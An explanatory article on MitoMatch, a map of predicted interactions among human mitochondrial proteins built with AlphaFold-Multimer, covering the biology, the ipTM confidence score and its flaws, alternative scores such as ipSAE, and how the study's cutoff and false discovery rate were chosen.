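# MitoMatch: Texas A&amp;M's AI-predicted map of interactions among human mitochondrial proteins

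## Mitochondrial proteins whose function is unknown, and the study that looked for their partners

MitoMatch is a computed map of which human mitochondrial proteins are likely to touch one another. Vishal Gohil's biochemistry laboratory at Texas A&M University built it with David Pagliarini's group at Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis. The paper, *The predicted interactome of the human mitochondrial proteome* by Swaminathan, Zulkifli and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Communications* on 25 August 2026, and Texas A&M announced the work in early November. The name MitoMatch refers to both the list of 2,895 predicted interactions and the free website that hosts it.

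Google DeepMind built AlphaFold-Multimer (AFM), a neural network that predicts the joint shape of two or more proteins from their sequences, to model complexes whose members are already known. Gohil's laboratory ran the existing network on almost every possible pair of human mitochondrial proteins and used its confidence score to predict whether the two proteins bind at all. The laboratory mapped the predicted interactions and followed up a few of them with experiments in yeast and human cells.

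### The inventory of mitochondrial proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. A gene specifies the order of the amino acids, which largely determines the shape. Proteins do most of the chemical and mechanical work of a cell, and they rarely act alone. Some bind to each other briefly, while others stay together as subunits of a lasting complex, such as cytochrome *c* oxidase, which has 13 subunits in mammals.

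Mitochondria are small bodies inside the cells of animals, plants and fungi. They are best known for turning the energy in food into ATP, the molecule that powers most other work in the cell. They also make amino acids, lipids, haem and iron–sulphur clusters, and help with immune responses and the controlled death of cells, as the review *Protein import in mitochondria biogenesis* describes. They descend from a bacterium that an ancestral cell took in, and they still carry a little of their own DNA. In humans, that DNA encodes 13 proteins, all parts of the respiratory chain, the machinery that uses oxygen to extract energy. Genes in the cell nucleus encode the other 99% of mitochondrial proteins. The cell builds these in the cytosol, the fluid outside the mitochondrion, then imports them and sorts each one to its place within the mitochondrion.

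A mitochondrion has two membranes, one inside the other, which give its proteins four possible locations. The outer membrane faces the cytosol, and the inner membrane carries the respiratory chain. The narrow intermembrane space lies between them, and the inner membrane encloses the matrix, where many of the metabolic enzymes work. A protein's location limits its possible partners, since one in the matrix would not normally meet one in the outer membrane. AFM receives the proteins' sequences but not their locations, so the locations offer an independent check on its predictions.

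The study took its list of proteins from MitoCarta, the standard inventory of mitochondrial proteins. Pagliarini was the lead author of the first version, published in 2008. The third, *MitoCarta3.0* (Rath, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), lists 1,136 human genes whose proteins reside in mitochondria. The two earlier versions scored genes on several kinds of evidence, including mass spectrometry (which identifies proteins by weighing their fragments) of mitochondria from 14 mouse tissues. For the third, annotators reviewed the literature by hand, removed 100 genes and added 78. They placed 525 proteins in the matrix, 359 in the inner membrane, 112 in the outer membrane and 53 in the intermembrane space. They could place about 90 others only in an unspecified membrane, or not at all.

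Rath and colleagues also drew up a list of 149 pathways, from the repair of mitochondrial DNA to the transport of small molecules, and assigned each protein to those in which experiments had shown it works directly. They found no such pathway for 101 proteins. Swaminathan and colleagues call these proteins uncharacterized, and finding partners for them was a main purpose of the screen. This gap matters to medicine because mutations in about 400 mitochondrial genes can cause inherited disease.

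The label "uncharacterized" is approximate. The inventory dates from 2020, and biologists have since learned something about a few of the 101 proteins. Swaminathan and colleagues mention TCAIM, which a 2025 study linked to the regulation of a central metabolic enzyme. Conversely, a protein can be assigned to a pathway even when its exact role is unknown. COA4 is named for its part in the assembly of cytochrome *c* oxidase, but biologists did not know which step it was involved in.

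Which proteins belong on the list is also a matter of judgement. Another inventory, the Integrated Mitochondrial Protein Index, holds 1,626 genes, and only 1,064 of them are in MitoCarta3.0. Rath and colleagues chose to be strict, which helps a screen by keeping out proteins that merely stick to mitochondria during purification. But a genuine mitochondrial protein missing from their list could not appear in MitoMatch.

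### What a partner reveals about function

When biologists don't know a protein's function, they can look for clues in what it binds, a shortcut called guilt by association. *Topology of molecular interaction networks* gives the usual form of the rule, which is that a protein probably shares whatever role most of the proteins it binds directly have. The reasoning is that a surface that closely fits one particular protein has usually evolved to do so, which suggests that the two proteins work together.

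Even when the inference is sound, it identifies a protein's pathway better than its role in that pathway. An uncharacterized protein that binds a known one could be a fellow subunit, a regulator, a chaperone (which helps other proteins fold), or an assembly factor (which helps put a complex together and then leaves). Swaminathan and colleagues list all of these possibilities and present a predicted partner as the starting point for a hypothesis.

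Some of a protein's partners are almost no help in working out its function. De Las Rivas and Fontanillo (2010), in *Protein–Protein Interactions Essentials*, note that every protein touches the ribosome while the cell is making it, many touch chaperones, and most eventually come into contact with the machinery that breaks proteins down. They would exclude such generic contacts from the definition of an interaction.

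Proteins that do many things cause a subtler problem. Gillis and Pavlidis showed in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* (2011) that a program could predict gene functions well from data with no information about which genes interact. The program only needed a record of which genes have many functions, and it could predict those genes every time. A method can therefore score well on known functions even if it gets no information from the associations.

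In *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule* (2012), the same two researchers, Gillis and Pavlidis, tested which links in a network help predict gene function. They took a yeast network of 72,481 links, hid the known functions of some genes, and measured how well the links recovered them. Then they deleted one link at a time and repeated the measurement for each of 1,746 functional categories. Most deletions changed almost nothing, but for most categories one link mattered a great deal. On average, the most important link accounted for 39% of the success. In mouse, a network of 4.5 million links performed no better than an artificial one of 23 well-chosen links among 45 genes. They concluded that guilt by association works case by case, when a biologist who knows the proteins picks out the connection that matters, and that automating it had lost this advantage.

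I think it would be too generous to say that this affects MitoMatch, or most such maps, less than it might before looking at how people use them.

Many of the networks that Gillis and Pavlidis tested mixed physical binding with looser associations, such as genes that switch on together, whereas a MitoMatch link is a prediction of physical contact. Swaminathan and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments on the two cases they pursued. But a reader who infers the function of each uncharacterized protein from the list alone is doing what Gillis and Pavlidis warned against in 2012.

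### Touching, and belonging to the same complex

Two proteins may be called partners because they touch or because they belong to the same complex, and laboratory methods do not always distinguish these cases. Physical contact between two proteins is called a direct, or binary, interaction. When Swaminathan and colleagues sorted known structures, they counted a pair as interacting if any non-hydrogen atom of one protein lay within 4 ångströms (0.4 nanometres) of a non-hydrogen atom of the other. Two proteins in the same complex may never touch because other subunits sit between them. De Las Rivas and Fontanillo give the example of the ribosome, whose proteins all serve one task but are not all in contact.

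Many proteins that belong to the same complex don't touch each other. To test a prediction program, Claussen, Woodcock-Girard and colleagues (2026), in *DirectContacts2*, gathered complexes of at least five components with known three-dimensional structures. They counted 638 pairs in contact and 898 pairs that only shared a complex, so about four pairs in ten touched. Knowing that two proteins share a complex may be enough to guess their pathway, but a biologist who wants to learn which protein passes copper to which needs to know which ones touch.

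The yeast two-hybrid method tests one pair of proteins at a time for physical contact. Proteins that switch genes on have two separable parts, one that binds to DNA and one that makes the cell start reading the gene. Researchers attach one part to protein A and the other to protein B, and put both into a yeast cell. If A binds to B, the parts come together and switch on a reporter gene, whose activity researchers can detect.

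The standard version works only in the nucleus, so it is poorly suited to membrane proteins (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *A Brief Progress in Methods for Deciphering Protein–Protein Interaction Networks*). This is a serious limitation here, since MitoCarta3.0 assigns more than 40% of its proteins to a membrane. According to *Recent advances in large-scale protein interactome mapping*, yeast also lacks some of the chemical modifications that human proteins need to bind, and the method can force together proteins that would never meet in a human cell. In tests cited by the review *Homo cerevisiae*, single binary assays detected only about 20–30% of well-established interactions, so a negative result is weak evidence that two proteins don't interact.

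Co-immunoprecipitation (co-IP) starts with an extract of broken cells or mitochondria. An antibody attached to a bead binds one protein, the bait. Researchers then collect and wash the beads, and identify the proteins that came with the bait by mass spectrometry or with other antibodies. Yang and colleagues call the method a "gold standard" for confirming interactions because the proteins keep their natural shape and modifications. But co-IP pulls out whole complexes, including proteins linked to the bait only through other proteins, and washing can break brief interactions.

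A chemical cross-linker ties neighbouring proteins together before extraction, which helps to preserve brief contacts. It does not by itself separate direct partners from indirect ones, as Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge about their own cross-linked co-IP data from yeast mitochondria. Researchers can better distinguish the two by identifying the exact amino acids that the linker joined, since those must have been within a few nanometres of each other. Without that step, a positive co-IP supports a predicted contact, but a third protein may bridge the pair.

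Proximity labelling does not require complexes to stay intact. Researchers fuse the bait to an enzyme that attaches biotin, a small molecule, to nearby proteins in the living cell. They then break the cells open, isolate the proteins that carry biotin and identify them by mass spectrometry. The method is good at detecting brief interactions, but a labelled protein may touch the bait, share a complex with it or merely have been close by. Labelling is therefore better evidence of which compartment a protein is in than of what it binds. When Rath and colleagues compared their compartment assignments with 11,569 pairs from a proximity map, 98% of the pairs were consistent with the assignments.

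Complexome profiling surveys many complexes at once. Researchers dissolve the mitochondrial membranes with a mild detergent, often digitonin, which, according to *Mass spectrometry proteomics for studying mitostasis*, preserves even fragile complexes relatively well. They separate the complexes by size on a gel, cut the gel into slices and measure the proteins in each slice. Proteins whose amounts rise and fall together along the gel probably travelled as one complex.

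Thinner gel slices give stronger evidence because they are less likely to contain unrelated complexes of similar size. *Mitochondrial complexome reveals quality-control pathways of protein import*, a study of yeast mitochondria, used 245 slices, each 0.3 millimetres wide. The technique can also support earlier results. In *Analysis of 953 Human Proteins from a Mitochondrial HEK293 Fraction*, 24 proteins that earlier experiments had pulled out together with the mitochondrial ribosome also travelled with its subunits on the gel. Such a match confirms that a protein associates with a complex but doesn't show which member of the complex it touches.

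The laboratory ran AFM on two proteins at a time, and the resulting predictions do not fully describe what happens in the cell. Swaminathan and colleagues caution that many of their pairs may come together only inside a larger complex, and that the score does not measure how tightly two proteins bind.

Gohil's laboratory studies how copper reaches cytochrome *c* oxidase, the respiratory-chain enzyme that consumes about 90% of the oxygen a cell uses. A series of proteins delivers the copper. Many of them seem to bind each other only briefly, which makes their contacts hard to detect, and most of the known contacts have no experimental structure. The laboratory lacked reliable assays for these proteins, so it tried AFM on them before turning to the rest of the mitochondrion. Earlier experiments had established a dozen contacts among them, which the laboratory could compare with AFM's predictions.

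## How AlphaFold-Multimer models two proteins together and scores the result

For each pair of proteins, Gohil's laboratory gave AFM the two amino-acid sequences and kept one number from the output, the ipTM (interface predicted template modelling score). This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures AFM's confidence in how it has positioned the two proteins relative to each other. DeepMind designed it to rank structural models. It often also works as a test of whether two proteins bind, but some of its failures result directly from its formula.

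AFM is an extension of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a single protein. Biologists had already found that they could model a pair with AlphaFold by joining the two chains with an artificial linker and submitting them as one protein. Evans, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer*, got better results by retraining the network on complexes. Gohil's laboratory used version 2.2, from 2022. According to Google DeepMind's *Releases*, this version produces far fewer models with clashing atoms than the original and is slightly more accurate. DeepMind trained it on structures that the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined protein structures, had released by 30 April 2018, so later structures can serve as a test. By the time the study appeared, version 2.3 (December 2022) and AlphaFold 3 (2024)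 had already come out.

### Finding related sequences and pairing them

AFM begins by searching databases for relatives of each protein, mostly the same protein in other species. One search covers UniProt, a catalogue of known protein sequences, and keeps up to 50,000 matches. AFM then lines up the matches in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), where each column holds the corresponding amino acid from every sequence.

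A protein's MSA does not depend on its partner, so the laboratory computed one for each of the 1,123 proteins in its screen and reused it for every pair that included the protein. Running a new search for both proteins in each of the 630,003 pairs would have required more than 1.2 million searches.

AFM then joins the two alignments by pairing sequences from the same species. This is simple when a species has one relative of each protein, but many species carry several similar copies of a gene, and only one of them may bind the partner. AFM ranks each protein's relatives within a species by their similarity to the original protein and pairs those of equal rank. If a species has three relatives of protein A and two of protein B, AFM makes two joined rows and leaves the third relative of A unpaired. Unpaired sequences stay in the alignment, with blanks in the other protein's columns, and still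 help AFM predict the shape of their own protein.

Ranking by similarity is a rule of thumb, because the closest relative of A need not bind the closest relative of B. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that no exact method exists. The first version of AFM had a separate rule for bacteria, which paired genes that seemed to lie near each other in the genome. Google DeepMind dropped that rule in version 2.2 because it did not improve accuracy on average.

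### Coevolution

Pairing matters because it can reveal coevolution, in which two positions change together across species. The invented alignment below shows four positions from each of two proteins.

| Species | Protein A | Protein B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | L K G V | S E A T |
| Mouse | L K G I | S E A T |
| Frog | L E G V | S K A S |
| Fly | L K G V | S E A S |
| Worm | L E G I | S K A T |
| Yeast | L K G I | S E A S |

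Each letter stands for an amino acid. K (lysine) carries a positive charge and E (glutamate) a negative one, and opposite charges attract. At the second position, wherever one protein has K, the other has E. A likely explanation is that the two positions touch. A mutation from K to E in protein A would have put two negative charges side by side and weakened the binding, until a mutation in protein B restored the attraction. The fourth positions also vary, but V and I in protein A do not pair consistently with T and S in protein B, so they give no hint of contact. Positions that never change, such as the G in protein A, give no hint either.

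The pattern depends on correct pairing. Joining the frog's protein A to the fly's protein B would put E beside E, and a few such mistakes would hide the match. Shared ancestry can also suggest a match where there is none. Human and mouse proteins are alike largely because both species inherited them from a recent common ancestor, so their two rows provide little more evidence than one.

A useful alignment therefore needs many different sequences. To measure this, Swaminathan and colleagues took only the paired part of each alignment, grouped its sequences at 80% identity, and counted the groups at each position. The median count is the alignment's depth. Among protein pairs that touch in known structures, those with a depth above 25 had a median ipTM above 0.6, and the score rose further with depth. More than 97% of the mitochondrial pairs had a depth of at least 25, so a shortage of sequences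 should rarely have been the main obstacle in the screen.

AFM learned during training to extract these correlations from the alignment, along with which positions stay the same, so it has no separate step for calculating them. Its predictions probably don't rely solely on evolutionary signals, although Swaminathan and colleagues write that they do. *A simple probabilistic AlphaFold interaction score* (Badonyi and Toth‐Petroczy, 2026) tested AlphaFold's confidence scores on proteins designed by computer to bind a target. These proteins have no evolutionary history with their targets, yet the scores had intermediate success at separating those that bound from those that did not. AFM does much worse with antibodies, and Evans and colleagues found that it generally could not predict their binding. Antibodies also do not coevolve with their targets across species, because each animal's immune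 system makes them afresh. Coevolution seems to be AFM's main evidence for how two natural proteins fit together, but AFM can sometimes work without it.

### Building the three-dimensional model

AFM keeps one table of numbers for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of residues, the amino acids in a chain. Each pair's entry comes to represent the residues' relative positions. The central part of the network, the Evoformer, exchanges information between the tables. If two columns of the alignment change together, the entry for the corresponding residues can shift towards a short distance. Extra labels mark whether the residues belong to the same chain. The last part of the network converts the tables into a position for every atom.

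AFM can also use known structures of related proteins as templates, but only for one chain at a time, so it cannot copy the arrangement of two proteins from a template of their complex. The laboratory excluded templates released after 30 April 2018.

In training, DeepMind compared AFM's models with the experimental structures and adjusted the network to reduce the errors. The penalty for errors between residues in the same chain stopped growing at 10 ångströms (Å), but the penalty between residues in different chains had no such limit, which trained the network more strongly to correct a badly misplaced partner. The network trained on pieces of up to 384 residues because whole complexes would have taken too much memory. For complexes, DeepMind centred half of these pieces on a residue at an interface, the surface where two chains meet.

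AFM consists of five networks with slightly different trained settings, and each produces its own model. The program normally ranks the models by 0.8 times the ipTM plus 0.2 times the pTM, which is a similar score for the whole structure. Gohil's laboratory instead ran each network once per pair and averaged the five ipTM values.

Evans and colleagues tested the original version on 1,321 interfaces between different proteins, none closely similar to the training structures. They graded the models with DockQ, a measure of how well a predicted interface matches the real one. AFM predicted the interface at least roughly correctly in 67% of cases and very accurately in 23%. Models with a high ipTM also tended to have a high DockQ. This supports using the ipTM to judge predictions of how two partners fit together, but every pair in the test was already known to touch, so the test did not show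 how AFM scores proteins that are not partners.

### Predicted aligned error and the ipTM formula

AFM estimates its own errors by predicting a distance called the aligned error. This is the distance between the predicted and true positions of one residue, *j*, when the two structures are overlaid so that another residue, *i*, matches in position and orientation. The network learns to predict this distance during training, when the true structure is available. For a new pair of proteins, it gives a probability for each of 64 distance ranges, each half an ångström wide, with everything beyond 32 Å included in the last. The average of that distribution is the predicted aligned error (PAE) for *i* and *j*.

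The PAE values form a square table with a row and a column for every residue in both proteins. A low value for two residues in the same protein indicates confidence in that protein's shape, while a low value for residues in different proteins indicates confidence in how the two proteins fit together. In one example from Evans and colleagues, AFM was confident about the shape of each chain, but the PAE between the chains was high, indicating low confidence in their relative position. The predicted arrangement was wrong, with a DockQ of only 0.04.

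The ipTM condenses the part of the table that concerns different proteins into one number. AFM first converts each error, *e*, into a term between 0 and 1:

term = 1 / (1 + (*e* / *d*₀)²)

A perfect placement gives 1, an error equal to *d*₀ gives 0.5, and a very large error gives almost 0. For each residue *i* in either protein, AFM averages the terms over all residues *j* of the other protein. It reports the highest average as the ipTM.

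The scale *d*₀ depends on length:

*d*₀ = 1.24 × ∛(*N* − 15) − 1.8

The formula comes from the TM-score, an older measure for comparing a predicted structure with a real one. Its inventors chose *d*₀ so that unrelated proteins would score about the same whatever their length. In the ipTM formula that Evans and colleagues published, *N* counts only the residues outside the chain that contains *i*. The released program uses the combined length of both chains, according to *Rēs ipSAE loquunt* (2025), a critique of the ipTM by Dunbrack, a structural biologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center. AFM also averages each term over the whole range of predicted errors. The examples below use a single error for simplicity, and Dunbrack found that the two calculations give similar results.

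### How floppy regions lower the score

Many proteins have long disordered stretches, which have no fixed shape, and these can lower a pair's score even when AFM models the contact well. For example, two proteins might have 200 residues each, with half of each protein folded and touching the other, and the remaining half disordered. Here *N* is 400, so *d*₀ is about 7.2 Å. If AFM places the folded halves with an error of 3 Å and the disordered halves with an error of 20 Å, a residue in one folded half has terms of about 0.85 with its partner's folded residues and 0.12 with its partner's disordered ones. The average is about 0.48, and no other residue has a higher one. The pair would miss the study's cutoff of 0.5 and be left out of MitoMatch.

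This happens only if both proteins have floppy regions. If the first protein were folded along its whole length, with an error of 3 Å throughout, a residue in the folded half of the second would score well against all of it. The ipTM would be 0.85, because AFM reports only the highest average for any residue. Cutting the floppy halves off both proteins would also raise the score. *N* would drop to 200 and *d*₀ to about 5.3 Å, and the same contact with the same errors would have an ipTM of 0.76.

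Dunbrack demonstrated the effect with KRAS and RAF1, two signalling proteins that bind each other. AFM gave an ipTM of 0.9 for the two folded parts that touch. Adding an artificial disordered tail to RAF1 alone left the score at 0.9, but adding 120 disordered residues to each protein reduced it to 0.59, even though the interface in the model had not changed. *FlyPredictome*, an atlas of predicted interactions in the fruit fly, reports the same problem with natural proteins. It lists several well-established pairs, including the tumour suppressor p53 and its regulator MDM2, that have low ipTM values despite clear interfaces in the PAE table.

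Among proteins that do not bind, longer pairs also tend to score higher, because *d*₀ grows with *N* and a given error therefore lowers the score less. An error of 20 Å contributes 0.12 when the two proteins total 400 residues, but about 0.32 when they total 2,000. *Predicting the protein interaction landscape of a free-living bacterium with pooled-AlphaFold3* found that protein size also biases the interface scores of AlphaFold 3, the newer program.

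### Why the ipTM is not a probability of binding

AFM returns a joint structure for any two sequences, whether or not the proteins bind (*PPIscreenML is a method for structure-based screening of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold*). Its multi-chain training examples were all complexes from the PDB. Some chains in a large complex do not touch each other, but DeepMind did not train the network on pairs of unrelated proteins labelled as non-binding. A low ipTM can mean that two proteins do not bind, or that they bind but AFM failed to predict how.

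The enzyme MAPK10 and the protein SH3BP5 illustrate the difference. An experimental structure shows a short stretch of SH3BP5 sitting in a groove on MAPK10. When Dunbrack gave AFM the full-length sequences, AFM put a different stretch in the groove and left the correct one about 100 Å away. The resulting model had an ipTM of 0.44. The score is appropriately low because the model is wrong, but anyone using it to test for binding would reject a real pair.

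A high rank does not guarantee a plausible structure either. *Topological links in predicted protein complex structures reveal limitations of AlphaFold* describes models of 841 pairs of human proteins that experiments had shown to interact, made with the same version of AFM that Gohil's laboratory used. For 21 pairs, the top-ranked model had the two proteins threaded through each other like links in a chain. Two proteins that fold separately and then meet could not normally become linked this way.

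An ipTM of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance that the proteins bind. Badonyi and Toth-Petroczy note that a TM-score of 0.5 is far above the scores of random structural matches, and that it is not simply related to the chance of an interaction. To find out how often a given score correctly indicates binding, researchers have to run AFM on pairs known to bind and on many pairs known not to.

Even a correct AFM prediction does not measure how tightly two proteins bind. It also does not show how many copies of each the real complex contains or under what conditions it forms, as Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge. The user chooses how many copies to submit, and the screen used one of each, so a protein that binds its partner only after pairing with a second copy of itself could score poorly. AFM also models protein chains without metal ions, lipids or a surrounding membrane, which is a notable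 gap for a laboratory that studies how copper reaches an enzyme in the inner membrane.

### Proposed repairs

Dunbrack proposed replacing the ipTM with ipSAE (interaction prediction score from aligned errors), which has the same general form but averages only over residues whose PAE is below a limit. Limits of 10 or 15 Å work best. ipSAE also calculates *d*₀ from the number of residues that pass the limit instead of the combined length of the proteins. It uses PAE values in place of the full error distributions, so researchers can compute it from files that AFM already produces.

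In the worked example, the floppy residues have an error of 20 Å, so ipSAE excludes them. The remaining 100 residues give a *d*₀ of about 3.7 Å and an ipSAE of about 0.60. Trimming the proteins before running AFM leaves the ipSAE unchanged but raises the ipTM from 0.48 to 0.76. The two scores are on different scales, so a cutoff chosen for one does not apply to the other.

The table gives Dunbrack's results for five pairs, with a PAE limit of 15 Å.

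| Pair | Known to bind? | ipTM | ipSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPK10 and SH3BP5 | Yes, but AFM placed the wrong stretch | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| RAF1 and KSR1 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| RAF1 (one domain) and lysozyme | No | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| p53 and MDM2 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| RAF1 and RIPK1 | No | 0.29 | 0.04 |

An ipTM cutoff of 0.5 would reject all five pairs, and no other cutoff would separate the pairs that bind from those that don't. The ipSAE identifies two of the three pairs that bind. It is low for the third because the predicted structure is wrong, so the score still reflects the accuracy of the structure.

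Adjusting *d*₀ is essential. With the PAE limit alone, RAF1 and RIPK1 would have scored 0.46, because a few residue pairs had low errors by chance and the formula averaged over only those. The smaller *d*₀ brought the score down to 0.04.

Dunbrack also compared 40 pairs from recent PDB structures with 70 false pairs made by shuffling the same proteins. With full-length sequences, the ipTM values of true and false pairs overlapped between about 0.3 and 0.7, and ipSAE separated them better. The test, run with AFM version 2.3, is good evidence that floppy regions distort the ipTM. But it is small, as he acknowledges, so it can't show how many more real interactions ipSAE would find in a large screen.

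Counting confident contacts also keeps floppy regions from diluting the score. *Structure and function of IWS1 in transcription elongation* treats a contact between two proteins as confident if the residues have atoms less than 5 Å apart and a PAE below 15 Å, and if AFM assigns reasonably high confidence to each residue's immediate surroundings. Floppy residues with large errors don't affect the count. But a broad interface tends to have more contacts than a narrow one, so a genuine interaction through a short stretch of protein may rank low.

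The count also depends on the cutoffs researchers choose. *FlyPredictome* instead uses a score called iLIS, which combines confidence in the wider region where the proteins meet with confidence in the residues in direct contact.

All of these scores come from a network that was never trained on non-binding pairs. *PPIscreenML* addresses this by adding a second program, trained to tell true pairs from decoys. Its developers started from 1,481 known complexes and made decoys by replacing both proteins in each with others of similar shape, which presumably do not bind each other. They ran AFM on the true and decoy pairs and trained the program on features of the resulting models, including PAE values and estimates of the physical forces at the interface. On complexes held back from training, the program ranked a true pair above a decoy 88% of the time, a modest improvement over 84% for the ipTM.

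Badonyi and Toth‐Petroczy's results are another reason not to expect too much from a new formula. Their own score, Pinc, uses the PAE to estimate the chance that each predicted contact is real, then averages these estimates. They compared it with the ipTM, ipSAE, iLIS and one specialized score on five sets of known binders and non-binders. In 14 of 16 comparisons, they found no significant difference in how well Pinc and the other score separated the two groups. Pinc did better in the other two, against the ipTM and ipSAE on computer-designed proteins. They caution that the tests were too small to settle which score is best and had a much smaller share of non-binding pairs than a real screen does.

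## Choosing a cutoff and estimating how many predictions are wrong

Gohil's laboratory had to choose an ipTM cutoff at or above which to call two proteins partners. A lower cutoff catches more real interactions but also admits more pairs that do not interact. Four rates describe how well a cutoff performs. Recall is the share of real interactions that score at or above the cutoff, and the false positive rate is the share of non-interacting pairs that do. Precision is the share of pairs at or above the cutoff that really interact. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of those pairs that do not, so a precision of 85% means an FDR of 15%.

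The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the FDR. If one in 800 non-interacting pairs passes the cutoff, the false positive rate is about 0.1%, but the FDR could be 1% or 60%, depending on how many of the tested pairs interact.

The laboratory ran AFM on two sets of protein pairs that were known or presumed either to interact or not to. It first used a large set from the PDB to test whether the ipTM could separate partners from non-partners, then used a much smaller set of mitochondrial proteins to choose the cutoff.

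### Pairs from recently solved structures

For the large set, Swaminathan and colleagues took structures deposited between 30 April 2018, when AFM's training data ended, and 18 December 2022. They split each complex of up to 100 chains into pairs and sorted the pairs by whether any atoms of the two chains came within 4 Å of each other. The two proteins had to come from the same species, with at least 50 amino acids each and fewer than 2,000 combined.

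Biologists keep solving new structures of familiar proteins, so a recent structure is not necessarily new to AFM. The laboratory therefore dropped a pair if either protein was more than 40% identical to a sequence in the training structures. It also grouped similar proteins and kept one pair for each combination of groups, so that no protein family dominated the result. Finally, it removed 504 non-interacting pairs that resembled an interacting pair elsewhere in the PDB. That left 1,338 interacting pairs and 15,005 non-interacting ones.

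The non-interacting pairs had a single peak in their scores, below 0.2. The interacting pairs had two peaks, one above 0.8 and another below 0.2. *Protein complexes in cells by AI‐assisted structural proteomics* had reported a similar pattern in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, where pairs with prior evidence of interaction split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, while random pairs formed one low-scoring group, with a few pairs scoring higher.

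The peak at low scores among real partners limits what any cutoff can achieve. AFM fails to model these pairs, so when a real pair scores 0.1, its score does not distinguish it from a pair that does not bind. A cutoff low enough to include it would also admit hundreds of thousands of other pairs.

Swaminathan and colleagues examined which features of real pairs go with high scores. Alignment depth mattered most. Scores were also higher when the contact involved more than 20 residues, counting both proteins, and when the full complex had few subunits. The effect of complex size is plausible, since two subunits of a large complex may stay together only because their neighbours hold them in place, and AFM modelled each pair without those neighbours. Only 110 of the 1,338 interacting pairs came from complexes of just two chains, so most of the set came from the larger, harder complexes. But the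 set is still easier than a collection of brief contacts would be, because proteins usually have to bind fairly firmly before anyone can solve their joint structure.

The non-interacting pairs are also unusual because each consists of two proteins from the same complex that do not touch, whereas most non-interacting pairs in a screen have nothing to do with each other. *Enhancing coevolutionary signals in protein–protein interaction prediction through clade-wise alignment integration* found that AFM gave higher contact probabilities to non-interacting proteins than to proteins connected only through other members of a complex. If that holds generally, the PDB set makes AFM look better at rejecting false pairs than it would be in a screen.

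A larger test suggests that the effect is small. Schmid and Walter (2025), in *Predictomes, a classifier-curated database of AlphaFold-modeled protein-protein interactions*, ran AFM on 40,000 random pairs of human proteins and on 3,770 pairs that share a complex without touching. AFM predicted at least five residue contacts with fair confidence for 25% of the random pairs and 24% of the pairs that share a complex. These figures also show how often AFM predicts contact where there is probably none.

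### Averaging the five models

Using the highest ipTM among AFM's five models to detect interactions is risky, because a pair that does not bind has five chances to score high by luck. If its scores are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the highest passes a cutoff of 0.5, but the mean is only 0.24. Taking the model with the highest ipTM is a more natural choice when the goal is to find the best structure.

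In the PDB set, switching from the highest score to the mean hardly changed the distribution for interacting pairs, but it left fewer non-interacting pairs with high scores. At 90% precision, the mean recovered about 40% of the interacting pairs and the highest score about 30%. Swaminathan and colleagues calculated both figures for a mixture with 100 non-interacting pairs to each interacting one. The set itself has only about 11 non-interacting pairs to each interacting one, which would have made the precision look better.

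Other groups have also found that a typical score works better than the top score. *Improving peptide-protein docking with AlphaFold-Multimer using forced sampling* tested AFM on proteins and short peptides that might bind them. Using the median score instead of the top one raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.57 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

Schmid and Walter measured agreement more directly, by scoring how much the models agree on which residues touch. They took 30 well-established pairs without known structures (except one whose structure appeared after AFM's training) and mixed each true partner with 1,000 random proteins. The true partner's median rank was 5.5 when ranked by agreement, compared with 17.5 by ipTM. A mean ipTM reflects agreement only indirectly, since it would still be high if five models each confidently put the partner in a different place.

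### The copper pathway and the cutoff of 0.5

The laboratory used the 12 known contacts among the proteins that deliver copper to cytochrome *c* oxidase to choose its cutoff. Experiments with purified proteins had confirmed 11 of them, and other evidence supports the twelfth, between COX1 and COX11. Many of the 12 are probably brief, so they test AFM on a kind of contact that the PDB set underrepresents.

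For comparison, the laboratory needed mitochondrial proteins that do not bind each other. Complex IV (cytochrome *c* oxidase) is the only one of the five respiratory complexes that contains copper, so Swaminathan and colleagues reasoned that proteins involved in copper delivery would not interact with the other four. They paired seven proteins that MitoCarta3.0 lists under copper metabolism with 115 subunits and assembly factors of complexes I, II, III and V, which gave 805 pairs.

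The highest-scoring non-interacting pair had a mean ipTM of about 0.5, so the researchers set the cutoff there. Eight of the 12 known interactions passed, a recall of 67%, and the researchers reported an FDR of about 15%. They then applied the same figure to the whole map, calling it an "apparent" FDR in the results and 85% precision in the introduction.

Schmid and Walter describe an ipTM above 0.5, the value used in this test, as the usual mark of a confident prediction. But there is no standard error rate that a screen has to meet. *Multimodal cell maps as a foundation for structural and functional genomics* used the median of five models, compared the scores with those of random pairs from different small assemblies, and accepted an FDR of 30%. Its cutoff was 0.39, on a scale that combines the ipTM with the pTM.

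The 15% is not a simple count. With eight real interactions above the cutoff, one false positive would make the FDR 11%, and two would make it 20%. One false positive does come close to the published figure if the laboratory again assumed 100 non-interacting pairs for each interacting one. The main text does not set out the calculation, so what follows is a reconstruction:

- real interactions found, per real interaction tested: 8 / 12 = 0.667
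- false positives, per 100 non-interacting pairs tested: 100 × 1 / 805 = 0.124
- FDR: 0.124 / (0.124 + 0.667) = 0.157, or about 16%

If this is right, the published error rate depends on a single pair of proteins and on the assumed ratio of 1 to 100.

### How the share of real pairs changes the error rate

The base rate is the share of tested pairs that really interact. The table, which is not from the paper, shows how the FDR changes with the base rate if AFM's performance stays the same. It assumes a recall of 8 in 12 and one false positive per 805 non-interacting pairs.

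| Non-interacting pairs for each real one | Found, per 100 real interactions | False positives, per 100 real interactions | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 67 | 12 | 16% |
| 200 | 67 | 25 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 67 | 124 | 65% |

Schmid and Walter saw the same effect with real predictions. They built test sets with 1 to 128 non-interacting pairs for each interacting pair. Recall did not depend on this ratio, but the FDR rose steadily with it.

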